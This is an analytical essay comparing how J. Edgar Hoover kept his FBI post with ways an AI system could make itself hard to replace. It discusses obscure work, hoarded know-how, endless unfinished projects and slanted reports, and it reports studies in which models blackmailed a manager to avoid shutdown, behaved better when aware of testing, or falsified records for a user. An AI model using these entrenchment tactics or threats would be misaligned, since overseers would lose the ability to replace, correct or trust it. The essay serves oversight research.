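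Hoover's FBI did all three. He required most agents to have a law degree and a spotless personal history, and he drilled them in details such as answering every telephone call within three rings. He presented the Bureau as a body of professionals with no interest in party politics. The Bureau had what one of his aides called a "stable" of politicians in Congress who would support it when asked. Nixon joined them as a young congressman in the late 1940s, and Hoover counted on him to fight for the FBI's budget and, if necessary, for Hoover's own job.

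An agency can keep its autonomy under a new head, so Carpenter's theory does not by itself explain why Hoover stayed. Hoover benefited personally because the public identified the FBI with him. His popularity raised S, the damage that an incumbent's supporters can do, and his reputation for competence lowered G, since few people expected a successor to do better. He could also mobilise his supporters quickly. When Hubert Humphrey accused the FBI of operating beyond the law during the 1968 presidential campaign, Hoover replied in the FBI's *Law Enforcement Bulletin*, which went to hundreds of newspapers and police agencies. He warned that a candidate was threatening to take over the FBI to suit his own whims.

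Hoover was also careful with this reputation. From 1965, when Congress and the courts had begun to examine FBI surveillance, he ordered agents to cut back sharply on wiretaps, mail monitoring, and illegal break-ins. Many of his officials resisted. Historians disagree about whether he meant the orders or only wanted a paper trail to show the courts, because the FBI continued its secret campaigns against political groups. Either way, he was protecting the Bureau's reputation, and he would have had less need to do so if his files alone had kept him in office.

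Hoover had real public support. Michigan Public's *Biography traces public support for J. Edgar Hoover* (2022) reports that in a poll on his quarrel with Martin Luther King, only 16% of respondents thought King was in the right. But the public was judging the FBI while knowing almost nothing about its secret work.

### The files

Soon after his appointment, Hoover began keeping an Official and Confidential File in his office, where his secretary, Helen Gandy, oversaw it. When he died, it contained 164 folders and about 17,700 pages, according to the guide to its microfilm edition, *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (Theoharis and Schipper, 1990). Some folders held damaging information about prominent people, including Eleanor Roosevelt, John F. Kennedy and the presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson. Others recorded wiretaps and break-ins that Hoover had authorised, some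 of which the FBI itself described as "clearly illegal".

The FBI gave each document in its central files a serial number and an index entry. A congressional committee could subpoena these documents, and senior officials in the Justice Department or the White House could ask to see them. Papers in Hoover's office had no serial number or index entry, so the Bureau could act as if they did not exist, and Hoover could have them destroyed without leaving a gap in the numbering.

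Hoover's "Do Not File" procedure did the same for break-ins. Officials recorded his authorisation in memoranda marked with those words and kept them out of the central records. Office of Justice Programs (1988), summarising a biography by Theoharis and John Stuart Cox, adds that the FBI regularly destroyed these papers. It also describes an "Obscene File" that Hoover started in 1925, and summary memoranda on the alleged subversive activities and immoral conduct of members of Congress.

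Gandy destroyed a second collection, the Personal and Confidential File, in the weeks after Hoover's death, as he had ordered. She told Congress in 1975 that it had been strictly personal, but the eight folders Hoover had moved from it to the other file in October and November 1971 all concerned official business. One described the "Do Not File" procedure. Theoharis and Schipper quote Hoover explaining that he kept some memoranda in the Personal and Confidential File so that most clerks and supervisors could not see them.

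These arrangements could protect Hoover in two ways. Damaging information about politicians gave them a reason to fear him, which raised H. Hiding the FBI's own illegal acts kept presidents and Congress from learning of good reasons to dismiss him, so they underestimated G. Theoharis's guide emphasizes concealment more. Weber had described how officials use secrecy to avoid control, but Hoover hid papers even from much of his own agency, so a successor could not count on inheriting them. Some of these papers were as dangerous to Hoover as to anyone else, because a president who obtained the record of the break-ins would have had ample grounds to remove him.

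### How strong is the evidence of blackmail?

In *FBI Director Hoover's Dirty Files* (2011), the journalist Ronald Kessler argues that Hoover's files guaranteed him his post for as long as he wanted it. Kessler relies mainly on the accounts of three former FBI officials and a Senate aide.

William Sullivan, who rose to become the Bureau's third-ranking official, said that when Hoover learned something about a senator, he would send a man to explain that the FBI had come across some information about, say, the senator's daughter, and thought the senator would want to know. From then on, Sullivan said, the senator was "right in his pocket". Lawrence Heim, another former official, confirmed the visits but said nobody had ever claimed to have been blackmailed. John McDermott, who had headed the Washington field office, said that collecting such stories put congressmen on notice and helped keep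 Hoover in power.

Roy Elson was an aide to Carl Hayden, a senator with great influence over the FBI's budget. In the early 1960s Elson had doubts about giving the Bureau extra money for its new headquarters. He said that Cartha DeLoach, the FBI's liaison with Congress, hinted that he knew about Elson's affairs. According to Elson, he suggested that they discuss it with the senator and told DeLoach to bring any photographs he had, and DeLoach backed off and said he had been joking. DeLoach said the conversation never happened.

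This is good evidence that the FBI used private information to influence Congress, even though Sullivan had a grudge against Hoover for forcing him out. It is much weaker evidence about why Hoover stayed in office, because members of Congress could not dismiss him. They could have investigated him or urged a president to act, so their silence helped him indirectly. Elson's case was about money for a building, and the threat failed.

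Kessler also argues that Hoover was slow to pursue the Mafia because its friends in Congress might try to remove him. This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's claim that the files made Hoover's job secure.

Only one of Kessler's detailed examples involves a president. On 22 March 1962, Hoover had lunch with Kennedy and told him that the FBI knew about his affair with Judith Campbell Exner, and that she was also having an affair with the Chicago mob boss Sam Giancana. A loyal FBI director would have needed to warn the president about this, but a blackmailer could have used the same words. Whatever Hoover intended, Kennedy learned that Hoover had this information.

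Theoharis called Hoover "an insubordinate bureaucrat in charge of a lawless organization" in a 1993 interview quoted in History News Network's *Marquette's Athan Theoharis Used Hoover's Secret Files*. Yet in his introduction to the files, he describes Hoover's keen interest in damaging information without claiming that blackmail kept Hoover in office.

Gage goes further in her biography *G-Man* (2022). She accepts that Hoover was skilled at blackmail and intimidation, but argues that no public servant could last 48 years without support from above and below. Kessler quoted this passage in The Washington Times (2022) and called the book "malarkey". But he answered it with the same testimony about Congress, which doesn't explain why eight presidents kept Hoover. A reviewer in Claremont Review of Books overstated Gage's argument, taking it to mean that Hoover's political masters depended on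 him and did not fear him.

Hoover would not have needed to threaten anyone, because a president's fear of what Hoover might reveal was enough to raise H. Kessler similarly says that the mere perception that Hoover had such information usually kept politicians in line. Silence was also safer for Hoover than an open threat, which a president could have used as grounds for dismissal. Elson could challenge DeLoach because DeLoach had hinted at something specific.

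The argument that Hoover stayed in office because presidents feared him fits almost any evidence. If nobody ever heard him make a threat, that could mean he was too feared to need one or that he never intended one. Private conversations in which a president discussed removing him are more useful evidence, and Nixon recorded several.

### What presidents got from Hoover

Hoover was useful to presidents, which gave them a reason besides fear to keep him. The Official and Confidential File, which supposedly frightened presidents, also records a service to one of them. The guide to the file lists hundreds of pages from 1945 about Thomas Corcoran, a well-connected Washington lawyer. They include transcripts of telephone calls and a list of wiretap summaries that the FBI delivered to the White House soon after Harry Truman became president.

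Hoover also helped people who might become president. The Nation's *This Is Not the First Time the FBI Has Interfered* quotes Sullivan's recollection that he and other agents spent days searching FBI files for anything that could help Thomas Dewey defeat Truman in 1948. Hoover apparently hoped Dewey would make him attorney general. Truman won and kept Hoover anyway. He may have thought removing Hoover would be too damaging, or he may not have known what the agents had done.

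Johnson seems to have valued Hoover's company as well as his work. Nixon later testified that Johnson had told him Hoover was often the only man Johnson could talk to. In Taylor's study of chief executives, part of what protected them was that directors found it personally hard to fire someone they liked. A president could have the same difficulty.

Favours could also become dangerous to the president who asked for them. In May 1969 *The New York Times* reported that the United States was secretly bombing Cambodia. To find the source, Nixon, Hoover and Nixon's foreign-policy adviser, Henry Kissinger, planned wiretaps on 17 officials and journalists. Gage writes that Nixon wanted no record of them. Hoover insisted on written authorisation from the attorney general and kept full logs, which gave him proof that Nixon had wanted the wiretaps.

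### Nixon tries to retire him

Nixon and Hoover had been friends for more than twenty years. *Nixon and Hoover*, an overview of their taped conversations, concludes that they agreed on far more than they disagreed on. But Hoover obstructed the Huston Plan, which Nixon approved in 1970 and which would have expanded the surveillance of left-wing groups by opening mail and tapping more telephones. The heads of four other intelligence agencies signed the report on which the plan was based. Hoover added written objections and said he would carry out the plan only if Nixon authorised the actions in writing. Nixon withdrew his approval. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that without Hoover's cooperation his decision would have mattered little. This is bureaucratic autonomy in Carpenter's sense, because an elected president gave way to an official he had the right to dismiss.

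By 1971 there was more to gain from replacing Hoover. According to History News Network's *Beverly Gage on J. Edgar Hoover*, an extract from a *New Yorker* review, he was 76 that autumn and spent hours of his afternoons napping in his office. In 1970, for the first time, half the Americans Gallup polled thought he should retire. In March 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent them to newspapers and members of Congress. The files exposed a secret FBI campaign to disrupt left-wing and civil-rights groups, and some members of Congress called for Hoover's resignation.

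That spring a congressman accused the FBI of bugging Congress, and there was talk of a congressional investigation. Nixon met with Hoover at Easter and described the meeting under oath in 1975 (National Archives, *Nixon Grand Jury Records*). By his account, Hoover offered to resign if he had become a liability, but said he would prefer to stand and fight. Nixon promised to keep him.

A prosecutor then told Nixon that notes from the time suggested Hoover had implied something else, namely that someone might ask him about wiretapping in an investigation and the taps might have to be disclosed. Nixon didn't remember this but thought Hoover might well have said it. If he did, he accurately described what an investigation would involve and also gave Nixon a strong reason to prevent one.

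By the autumn Nixon's staff had spent months planning Hoover's departure and had considered offering him a seat on the Supreme Court. They wrote Nixon a script for a White House breakfast with Hoover that promised "full honors (medal, dinner etc.)" if Hoover stepped down. The two men talked for almost an hour, but Nixon could not bring himself to recite the script. When Nixon did raise resignation, by Gage's account, Hoover said he would go if Nixon directly asked him to. Hoover had forced the president to take responsibility in the same way over the wiretaps and the Huston Plan. Nixon feared a backlash from Hoover's right-wing supporters and the exposure of White House operations, and he decided to leave Hoover in place for the time being.

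On 25 October 1971, Nixon was still looking for a way to remove Hoover. He and his adviser John Ehrlichman discussed a memorandum on Hoover by G. Gordon Liddy, a former FBI agent. Liddy's first argument against removing Hoover at once was that Hoover might resist and carry out a threat against the president. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting in the Oval Office* records Nixon telling Ehrlichman that Hoover might "pull down the temple with him, including me". Nixon then added that he didn't think Hoover would want to, because Hoover considered himself a patriot.

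Nixon spent more of the conversation on finding a successor. He expected Hoover to use his contacts to discredit any nominee. The Senate would have to confirm the new director, and Nixon predicted one of the "hellest, damnedest" confirmation fights anyone had seen. If he chose Patrick Gray, a Justice Department official, opponents would call Gray a Nixon stooge. If he chose someone from inside the FBI, they would demand an outsider. Near the end, he called the confirmation problem insurmountable. In the four-part scheme, H came up first, but S and L took up most of the discussion.

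Nixon's plan was for Hoover to announce that he would retire after the 1972 election, so that whoever won could choose the next director. This would keep the FBI out of the campaign and postpone the confirmation fight. Ehrlichman said Hoover might find it hard to maintain discipline once everyone knew he was leaving, but added that everyone already knew. Neither man suggested that the FBI would stop working without Hoover. Nixon called the bureau inefficient and said nobody could justify having a 78-year-old director.

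Nixon and Ehrlichman were also worried about Sullivan, who had arranged the secret wiretaps and whom Hoover had dismissed a few weeks earlier. Nixon asked, "Will he rat on us?" Ehrlichman replied that it depended on how Sullivan was treated, and Nixon thought they had better do something for him. Neither man mentioned any threat from Sullivan. By then Sullivan had taken the wiretap logs from the FBI, and on 8 October Nixon had agreed that Ehrlichman should keep them. Hoover no longer had the logs, but he still knew what was in them.

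In his 1975 testimony, Nixon denied that Hoover had ever threatened him, directly or indirectly. He said that Ehrlichman, Liddy and Attorney General John Mitchell had thought Hoover might use the wiretaps for blackmail. He claimed to have kept Hoover because he knew of no better man for the job. His denial is consistent with the tape, on which he is afraid of what Hoover might do but describes no threat. His reason for keeping Hoover is harder to believe, since on the tape he calls Hoover too old and discusses possible replacements. Nixon also had a reason to play down the danger from the wiretaps, because the grand jury was investigating them.

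In 1987 NBC News reported that Nixon had decided in October 1971 to end Hoover's tenure and make him a "consultant to the President". *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) says the papers on the decision did not make clear whether Nixon ever told him. *Resources for J. Edgar Hoover* (Nixon Presidential Library) records that Nixon helped celebrate Hoover's birthday aboard the presidential plane on 31 December 1971, the day before Hoover turned 77. Hoover was still director when he died four months later.

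So at least one president saw the harm Hoover might do as a reason not to remove him. We can't tell from the conversation whether Kennedy or Johnson did the same, let alone Coolidge. Hoover had already been director for 44 years when Nixon took office.

### After Hoover's death

Hoover's household found him dead on the morning of 2 May 1972. Nixon had dreaded a confirmation fight over a successor, and he postponed it by naming Gray acting director the next day.

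The FBI kept working. Gray relaxed the dress code, admitted women as agents and let staff drink coffee where Hoover had forbidden it. Six weeks after Hoover's death, police arrested five men with White House connections at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. The FBI investigated the case and conducted hundreds of interviews. This shows that the Bureau could operate without Hoover, though not how well it performed.

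Gray had much more trouble with the staff's loyalty. Nixon had told him to make sure the FBI was completely loyal to the administration, and many of Hoover's men resented having an outsider in charge. Mark Felt, the most senior of them, had expected to get the job. He ran the day-to-day Watergate investigation while secretly helping *Washington Post* reporter Bob Woodward. Gage argues that Felt was defending the independence Hoover had taught him to value. Felt's anger at being passed over may also have mattered, and there might have been no revolt if the new director had come from inside the Bureau.

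By the end of 1972 the White House suspected Felt of leaking, but Nixon did not fire him for fear that he would reveal more. Felt stayed until June 1973, longer than Gray, who left after admitting that he had burned politically sensitive files at the request of a White House lawyer. For a few months, Felt was protected by what he could reveal, as people usually say Hoover was, although Felt had no private archive and had not spent 48 years in office.

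After Nixon resigned in 1974, Congress examined Hoover's record, and in 1975 Senator Frank Church opened hearings on abuses by the FBI and the CIA. Gage describes the Church Committee's conclusion as a devastating verdict on a rogue agency that had abused the civil liberties of millions of Americans. The committee documented the Huston Plan, the wiretaps on officials and journalists, and COINTELPRO, the disruption programme first exposed by the Media burglary.

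It helped reveal how far that programme had gone, as did journalists and people who requested FBI records. The FBI had recorded King's sexual encounters in hotel rooms, then sent him the tapes with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. The FBI also spread a false rumour that the actress Jean Seberg was pregnant by a member of the Black Panthers, a radical Black political group.

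A separate investigation by the Justice Department and the FBI in the mid-1970s found smaller abuses. Kessler reports that FBI employees had built a fish pond and a rear deck at Hoover's house, prepared his tax returns, and written a book that he published under his own name, keeping part of the proceeds. Some agents had kept lists of this work. A president who knew about the lists and wanted to dismiss Hoover could have used them to do so without involving anyone's secrets.

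Kessler writes that before the hearings, members of Congress did not want to know what the FBI and the CIA were doing. Gage told Michigan Public that there were almost no mechanisms to hold Hoover accountable, and that the congressional committees that now oversee intelligence did not yet exist. Congress has since also limited FBI directors to ten years in office.

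## Which knowledge-based tactics an AI system could use

When Nixon talked about removing Hoover, he clearly meant replacing him with another director. Removing an AI system can mean several different things, because one trained model can do thousands of jobs at once.

### Four kinds of replacement

A model is the trained AI system, and an instance is one running copy of it. Suppose a city uses AI to answer letters about parking fines. The city could replace the instance handling a letter with another instance, move to a newer version of the model, switch to a rival company's product, or give the work back to clerks.

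| What the city replaces | What the successor starts with | What the city may lose |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | The same training, plus any notes the city saved | Whatever the instance had worked out but not saved |
| The model version | The same files, instructions and software connections | Habits of the old version that staff had come to rely on |
| The provider's product | The files and records the city can export | Settings, notes and custom training that work only with the old provider |
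| AI in that role altogether | The letters and the rules | The work itself, if no clerk still knows how to do it |

The work lost, W in the removal condition, might be a few minutes when replacing an instance and several years when replacing AI altogether. A claim that an organisation can't do without its AI system means little unless the person making it specifies which of these replacements they mean.

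### An official or an apparatus?

Weber thought individual officials were easy to replace but the whole apparatus was not. An instance of an AI model resembles one of his officials but is even easier to replace, because a new official has to learn the job, while another instance of the same model starts with the same training. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast between human expertise, which takes years to acquire and can't be copied directly, and an AI system, which anyone with the model and enough computing power can replicate.

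A model that holds thousands of posts looks more like the apparatus. Retiring it would empty every post on the same day, and the organisation might have nobody trained to step in. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and argue that some AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or determine loan approvals, have become a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. These systems may be that influential, but that doesn't make them hard to remove. A bank whose lending system turns down a thousand people a day could still buy a different one.

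Weber's apparatus was hard to replace partly because no country keeps a second trained civil service in reserve. Rival AI companies do have trained models ready, and each model can fill as many posts as the available computing power allows. Suppose a ministry uses one model in 3,000 posts that cover 12 kinds of work. It would have to recruit and train 3,000 people to replace that many officials, but it can replace the model by testing a successor on the 12 kinds of work and then starting it in every post at once. Any fault the tests miss would then be present in all the posts. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models.

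Weber's argument fits best when the ministry wants to stop using AI for the work altogether. If the minister has decided not to trust any AI model, switching to a rival's would not help. The ministry would need people with the training and habits Weber described, and they may have left years ago.

These differences also affect who gains from a tactic. If an AI system writes programs that other AI systems can follow but no person can, AI becomes harder to remove from the role, but that particular system is no harder to replace with a competing AI system.

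### Work that others cannot follow

Shleifer and Vishny's secretary was hard to replace because a successor would take much longer than she did to find anything in her files. The tactic works only if somebody will have to understand the work later and a successor would find it harder to understand than the incumbent does.

AI systems now produce a lot of such work in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that went into production, not scripts or experiments. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the figure doesn't show how many of those lines an engineer understands.

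Engineers normally learn about one another's code by reviewing it. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before the company accepts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

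| Share of pull requests that received | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company did not have to undo accepted changes more often than before, which is reassuring about obvious errors. But He and colleagues note that this does not measure maintainability, meaning how easily someone else could work on the code later. Maintainability matters more for how hard the AI would be to replace.

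Two experiments examined understanding more directly. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants wrote some code themselves and generated some with a language model. All of them said that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, and nine said that it feels more like unknown code. But about half rated their understanding of the generated and self-written code in the experiment as equal. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, did not improve participants' understanding of an unfamiliar program they worked on. The best performer on the task passed all 13 tests of the finished work but scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

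The first study compares AI-written code with code that people wrote themselves, and the second compares people's understanding with and without Copilot. But an organisation that loses a human programmer is also left with code that its remaining staff did not write, so it is more useful to compare taking over from an AI system with taking over from a departed colleague. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when later developers built on code written with AI help. People probably do understand a shrinking share of their own software, but there is little evidence that AI-written code is harder to take over than code written by another person.

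The best counterexample to this tactic is Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun, the popular toolkit he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used Claude to translate the 535,496 lines in 11 days, which would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimated that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. The translation broke 19 known things that had worked before, and the team has fixed them all. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which confirms that the new version is in everyday use.

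An AI system that can write more code than people can read can usually read more than they can, too. A principal who can't follow one system's work can therefore pay another to explain, test or rewrite it. At 31 cents a line, a confusing program of 10,000 lines would add about $3,100 to the cost of replacing its author.

Few organisations would get that price, though. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. Sumner had written the original and knew where to look for mistakes. He also asked for a mechanical translation, which preserves what a program does without anyone having to work out why. Nobody had tried to make the original confusing. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased Anthropic model, so the case doesn't show how well a rival's model would handle code that Claude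 had written.

The tests mattered most, because Sumner used them to check whether the new version behaved like the old one. Without them, a successor could rewrite everything quickly and still not know whether the result was correct. An AI system that writes both a program and its tests therefore has more influence over how replaceable it is than one that writes only the program.

### Know-how kept only in the incumbent's memory

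If only the caretaker knows which valve drains the boiler, that knowledge is lost when he leaves. To use this as a tactic, an incumbent needs a memory that nobody else can access and enough time in the post to fill it.

An AI model's general skills are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which every instance shares. What an instance learns about a particular job is in its context (the text it is currently working with) or in notes that it saves. An operator can usually copy both. If nobody saves the context, the know-how in it disappears when the instance stops, just as the caretaker's did, but an instance that ran for an afternoon has built up much less know-how than he did in thirty years of looking after the boiler.

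Sumner's project shows how easily such know-how can pass from one instance to another. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in his code, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other instances compiled a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Up to 64 instances at a time then worked from these two documents. Separate instances reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it and still caught serious errors, including a change that would have freed the same memory twice.

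In older software, people may still hold more of the unwritten knowledge than AI systems do. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI on their own large projects. The participants reported that the tools didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the code. AI systems have improved greatly since then, but a study by He and colleagues found a similar pattern in more recent data. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in codebases begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation.

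The main objection is that nobody can read a model's weights like a manual. Suppose an insurer has a provider train a model further on ten years of its claims. The insurer can run a thousand copies of the result, but it can't move what the model learned into a rival provider's product. It can give the old model sample claims and record the answers, whereas nobody can question a caretaker who has died. However, the sample may miss the rare cases that matter most. The insurer also can't move the model's notes if the provider stores them in a form that only its own software can use.

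This mainly protects the provider, because the insurer can't easily leave it. The insurer can still replace any instance within seconds, and the provider can retire the model whenever it likes. The insurer can become dependent on the provider even if the model has hidden nothing.

### Always midway through unfinished work

The plant manager who always had another project under way relied on three conditions. His projects were worth little until he finished them, a newcomer would have had to reconstruct his plan, and he had some say over when the next project began.

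The Bun translation went through a stage like this. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the instances rewrote all the code in about two days, but none of it would compile into a working program, and about 1,600 errors remained. If Sumner had given up then, he would have paid for half a million lines of code he could not use.

But Sumner could have handed the work to another system fairly easily, because the instances had saved their changes in thousands of small steps, the plan was in the guides, and the old version of Bun still worked. He did have to interrupt the job, because about two minutes into the full run the instances began shelving and discarding one another's changes. He had Claude change the instructions to forbid this, and the work resumed.

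An operator can also let a model finish its current tasks while its successor takes all the new ones. If no task lasts longer than eight hours, the old model will have no unfinished work after that time. This removes the manager's best protection, as long as the operator decides which model gets each new task.

However, restoring a saved version doesn't undo everything. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours. Backups can restore files, but they can't undo an outage that customers have already been through. Similarly, an agent negotiating with forty suppliers may already have made promises to half of them. Going back to last week's version of the agent would erase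 its record of those promises but leave them in force.

The problem may grow as AI systems take on longer projects. Anthropic expects that, if the current trend continues, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. An AI system may finish such a task much faster than a person, but a successor that takes over partway through has more to reconstruct than it would with a small repair. If the system also decides when to begin the next stage, it could always have one under way, and an operator would find this hard to tell from diligence.

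### Controlling what the principal learns

Weber's minister depended on his officials to tell him whether a two-week limit on building permits would work. This tactic works only if the principal relies on the incumbent's account and has no practical way to check it.

Many operators are in that position. An agent may change hundreds of files and then summarize its work in one paragraph, which may be all that anyone reads. AI systems increasingly check the work too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, more changes received an automated review than a human one. Anthropic measures how often Claude succeeds at programming tasks by asking another instance of Claude to judge. This may be a sensible way to save time, but a manager who sees only the resulting percentage is relying entirely on Claude's judgment of Claude's work.

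Replacing the instance hardly helps, because another instance of the same model is likely to give the same answer, even more so than the next head of Weber's permit office, who would probably have told the minister the same thing. Sumner used separate instances as reviewers because he thought an instance would be biased towards accepting code it had written, as human authors are. He told the reviewers to assume that the code was wrong. Such reviews can reduce that bias but can't catch an error that the model makes every time. A model from another provider might catch it, and so might a person who reads part of the work, as Sumner also did.

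Human officials can escape scrutiny in ways that AI systems usually can't. Hoover kept papers out of the FBI's index and had conversations that nobody recorded. An AI system's messages, commands and file changes all pass through computers controlled by someone else, who can log them. An operator can also question two copies of the system separately, or restore it to the moment before a decision and ask again in different words, which nobody can do with a human official.

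Anthropic has used this kind of replay to test models' judgement rather than their honesty. Its staff took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed several models only what had happened up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate instance of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, preferred one recent model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, though Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have done better. The exercise shows that an operator with good records can rerun a decision.

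Records help only if the principal has them and can understand them. Bollinger and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot see many of the most revealing records, such as a provider's internal logs. A city that rents a model may see only its answers. Even an operator with every log may have far too many to read, and the obvious solution, having an AI system summarise them, would leave the operator relying on an AI system again. Researchers can also examine a model's weights and internal activity, but so far they can interpret only part of what they find.

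An AI system is much easier to inspect than an official, but an operator who doesn't inspect it can end up as poorly informed as Weber's minister, who lacked the knowledge to judge his officials' answers. The operator may lack only the time, which is easier to fix if somebody is willing to pay for it.

### Dependence without intent

The maintenance workers in the French tobacco factories made the blueprints disappear. An organisation that uses AI can lose similar knowledge by accident, without bad faith by a person or a machine. Rohde argues that this could happen when AI produces work that looks as good as a skilled person's and managers conclude that they no longer need the skill. They hire fewer people, beginners stop learning the trade, and experienced staff leave. The loss becomes visible when something breaks that only those people could have repaired. Rohde bases this argument on other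 people's research and doesn't measure how often the whole sequence occurs.

Suppose two of a firm's ten accountants retire every year, and the firm doesn't replace them because an AI system does more of the bookkeeping each year. After five years, the firm may still be able to switch to another company's AI as cheaply as before, but going back to human bookkeeping, which would have been easy at the start, now means recruiting and training a whole department.

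Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms in this direction, because those that insist on close human oversight will be slower than their rivals. People also have less reason to learn a job that they expect AI to take over, which makes AI harder to do without. In their account, humans could lose influence over the economy in this way even if no AI system sought power.

Supervision can also weaken gradually. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and reviewed research, and concluded that as agents prove useful, operators check the agents' work less critically, lose track of it, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Anthropic quotes an employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This single remark shows only that the problem can occur, even at a company whose staff know these systems unusually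 well.

Delegating work to an AI system does not by itself give the system power over people. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The firm without accountants still has the right to decide, but one of its options has become very expensive.

No deployed AI system is known to have made its work obscure, withheld know-how, prolonged a project or slanted its reports to keep its place. This is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders can't see most of the relevant records and each of these behaviours has innocent explanations. The same was true of Terry Childs's behaviour for more than a year. But an operator can test an AI system in a way that San Francisco couldn't test Childs, by giving copies of the system the same task, telling only half of them that a replacement is coming, and checking whether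 those copies leave worse notes.

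## Which tactics depended on human social position

J. Edgar Hoover was famous, had friends in Congress, and could have kept talking if a president had dismissed him. These advantages came from his social position, meaning the things a person has because others recognise them, such as an office, a reputation, friendships or legal rights. An AI system starts with none of these, but it may have substitutes for some and could rely on people for others.

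### Secrets and threats

A secret protects an incumbent only if the principal believes that the incumbent knows it and might reveal it. The incumbent also needs a way to reach people who would care. Hoover had that access, and because he was director of the FBI, a senator would have taken a hint from him seriously without seeing any photographs. An AI system that handles a company's email has far less standing, but it may not need any if it can forward the emails as proof.

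In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models facing replacement could find a compromising secret. The Decoder reports that 16 models from several companies worked as email agents in simulated firms, with access to sensitive data and no human oversight of their messages. In one scenario, the model found information that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the manager stopped the shutdown, although nobody had prompted it to act maliciously.

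*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, the highest rate in the study. According to NDTV, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 79%. The study also found that models could act harmfully without any motive of self-preservation, so a blackmail email does not prove that a model was trying to keep its post.

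These rates are a poor guide to how often an AI system would blackmail anyone at work, because Anthropic invented the company, the affair and the planned shutdown, and put the evidence where the model would find it. The tests do show that a model can recognise that a secret could be used to pressure someone, and can write the threat without help.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the same test. Anthropic mainly blames the earlier failures on safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a person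 faced the dilemma and the model gave advice.

But a model may behave well because it recognises the test. In a report quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had chosen not to give full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said it was being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that suppressing the internal signs of this awareness in Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The improvement since Opus 4 is therefore probably real but smaller than a fall from 96% to zero.

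### Why Hoover's silence worked better

A written threat from an AI system gives the principal grounds to remove it at once, which Hoover's silence did not. Hoover could also have talked after leaving, and an AI system usually can't. For a secret, the harm part of the removal cost is

H = (chance of exposure after removal − chance of exposure if the incumbent stays) × damage.

Suppose exposure of a secret would do a president 50 units of harm. If the chance of exposure is 2% while the official stays and 12% after he is fired, firing him raises the expected harm by 5, so H is 5. An AI agent might also have a 2% chance of leaking an equally harmful secret while it is running, but almost none after its operator stops it. H is then about −1, so removing the agent makes the operator slightly safer. Removing it is dangerous only if it learns of the decision early and can still send messages, as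 the models in Anthropic's test could.

This difference matters most when the incumbent has helped with something improper, as Hoover did with Nixon's wiretaps. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder closing his startup asked an AI agent on his laptop to send investors a figure that left out $35,000 he had paid himself. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, sent it, then removed the payment from a company file when he asked. It altered records this way in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it told the company's lawyer what it had found and warned the investors, even though the founder had ordered it to stop. The founder was in danger as long as the agent kept running, whereas Nixon feared what Hoover would do after he was removed from office.

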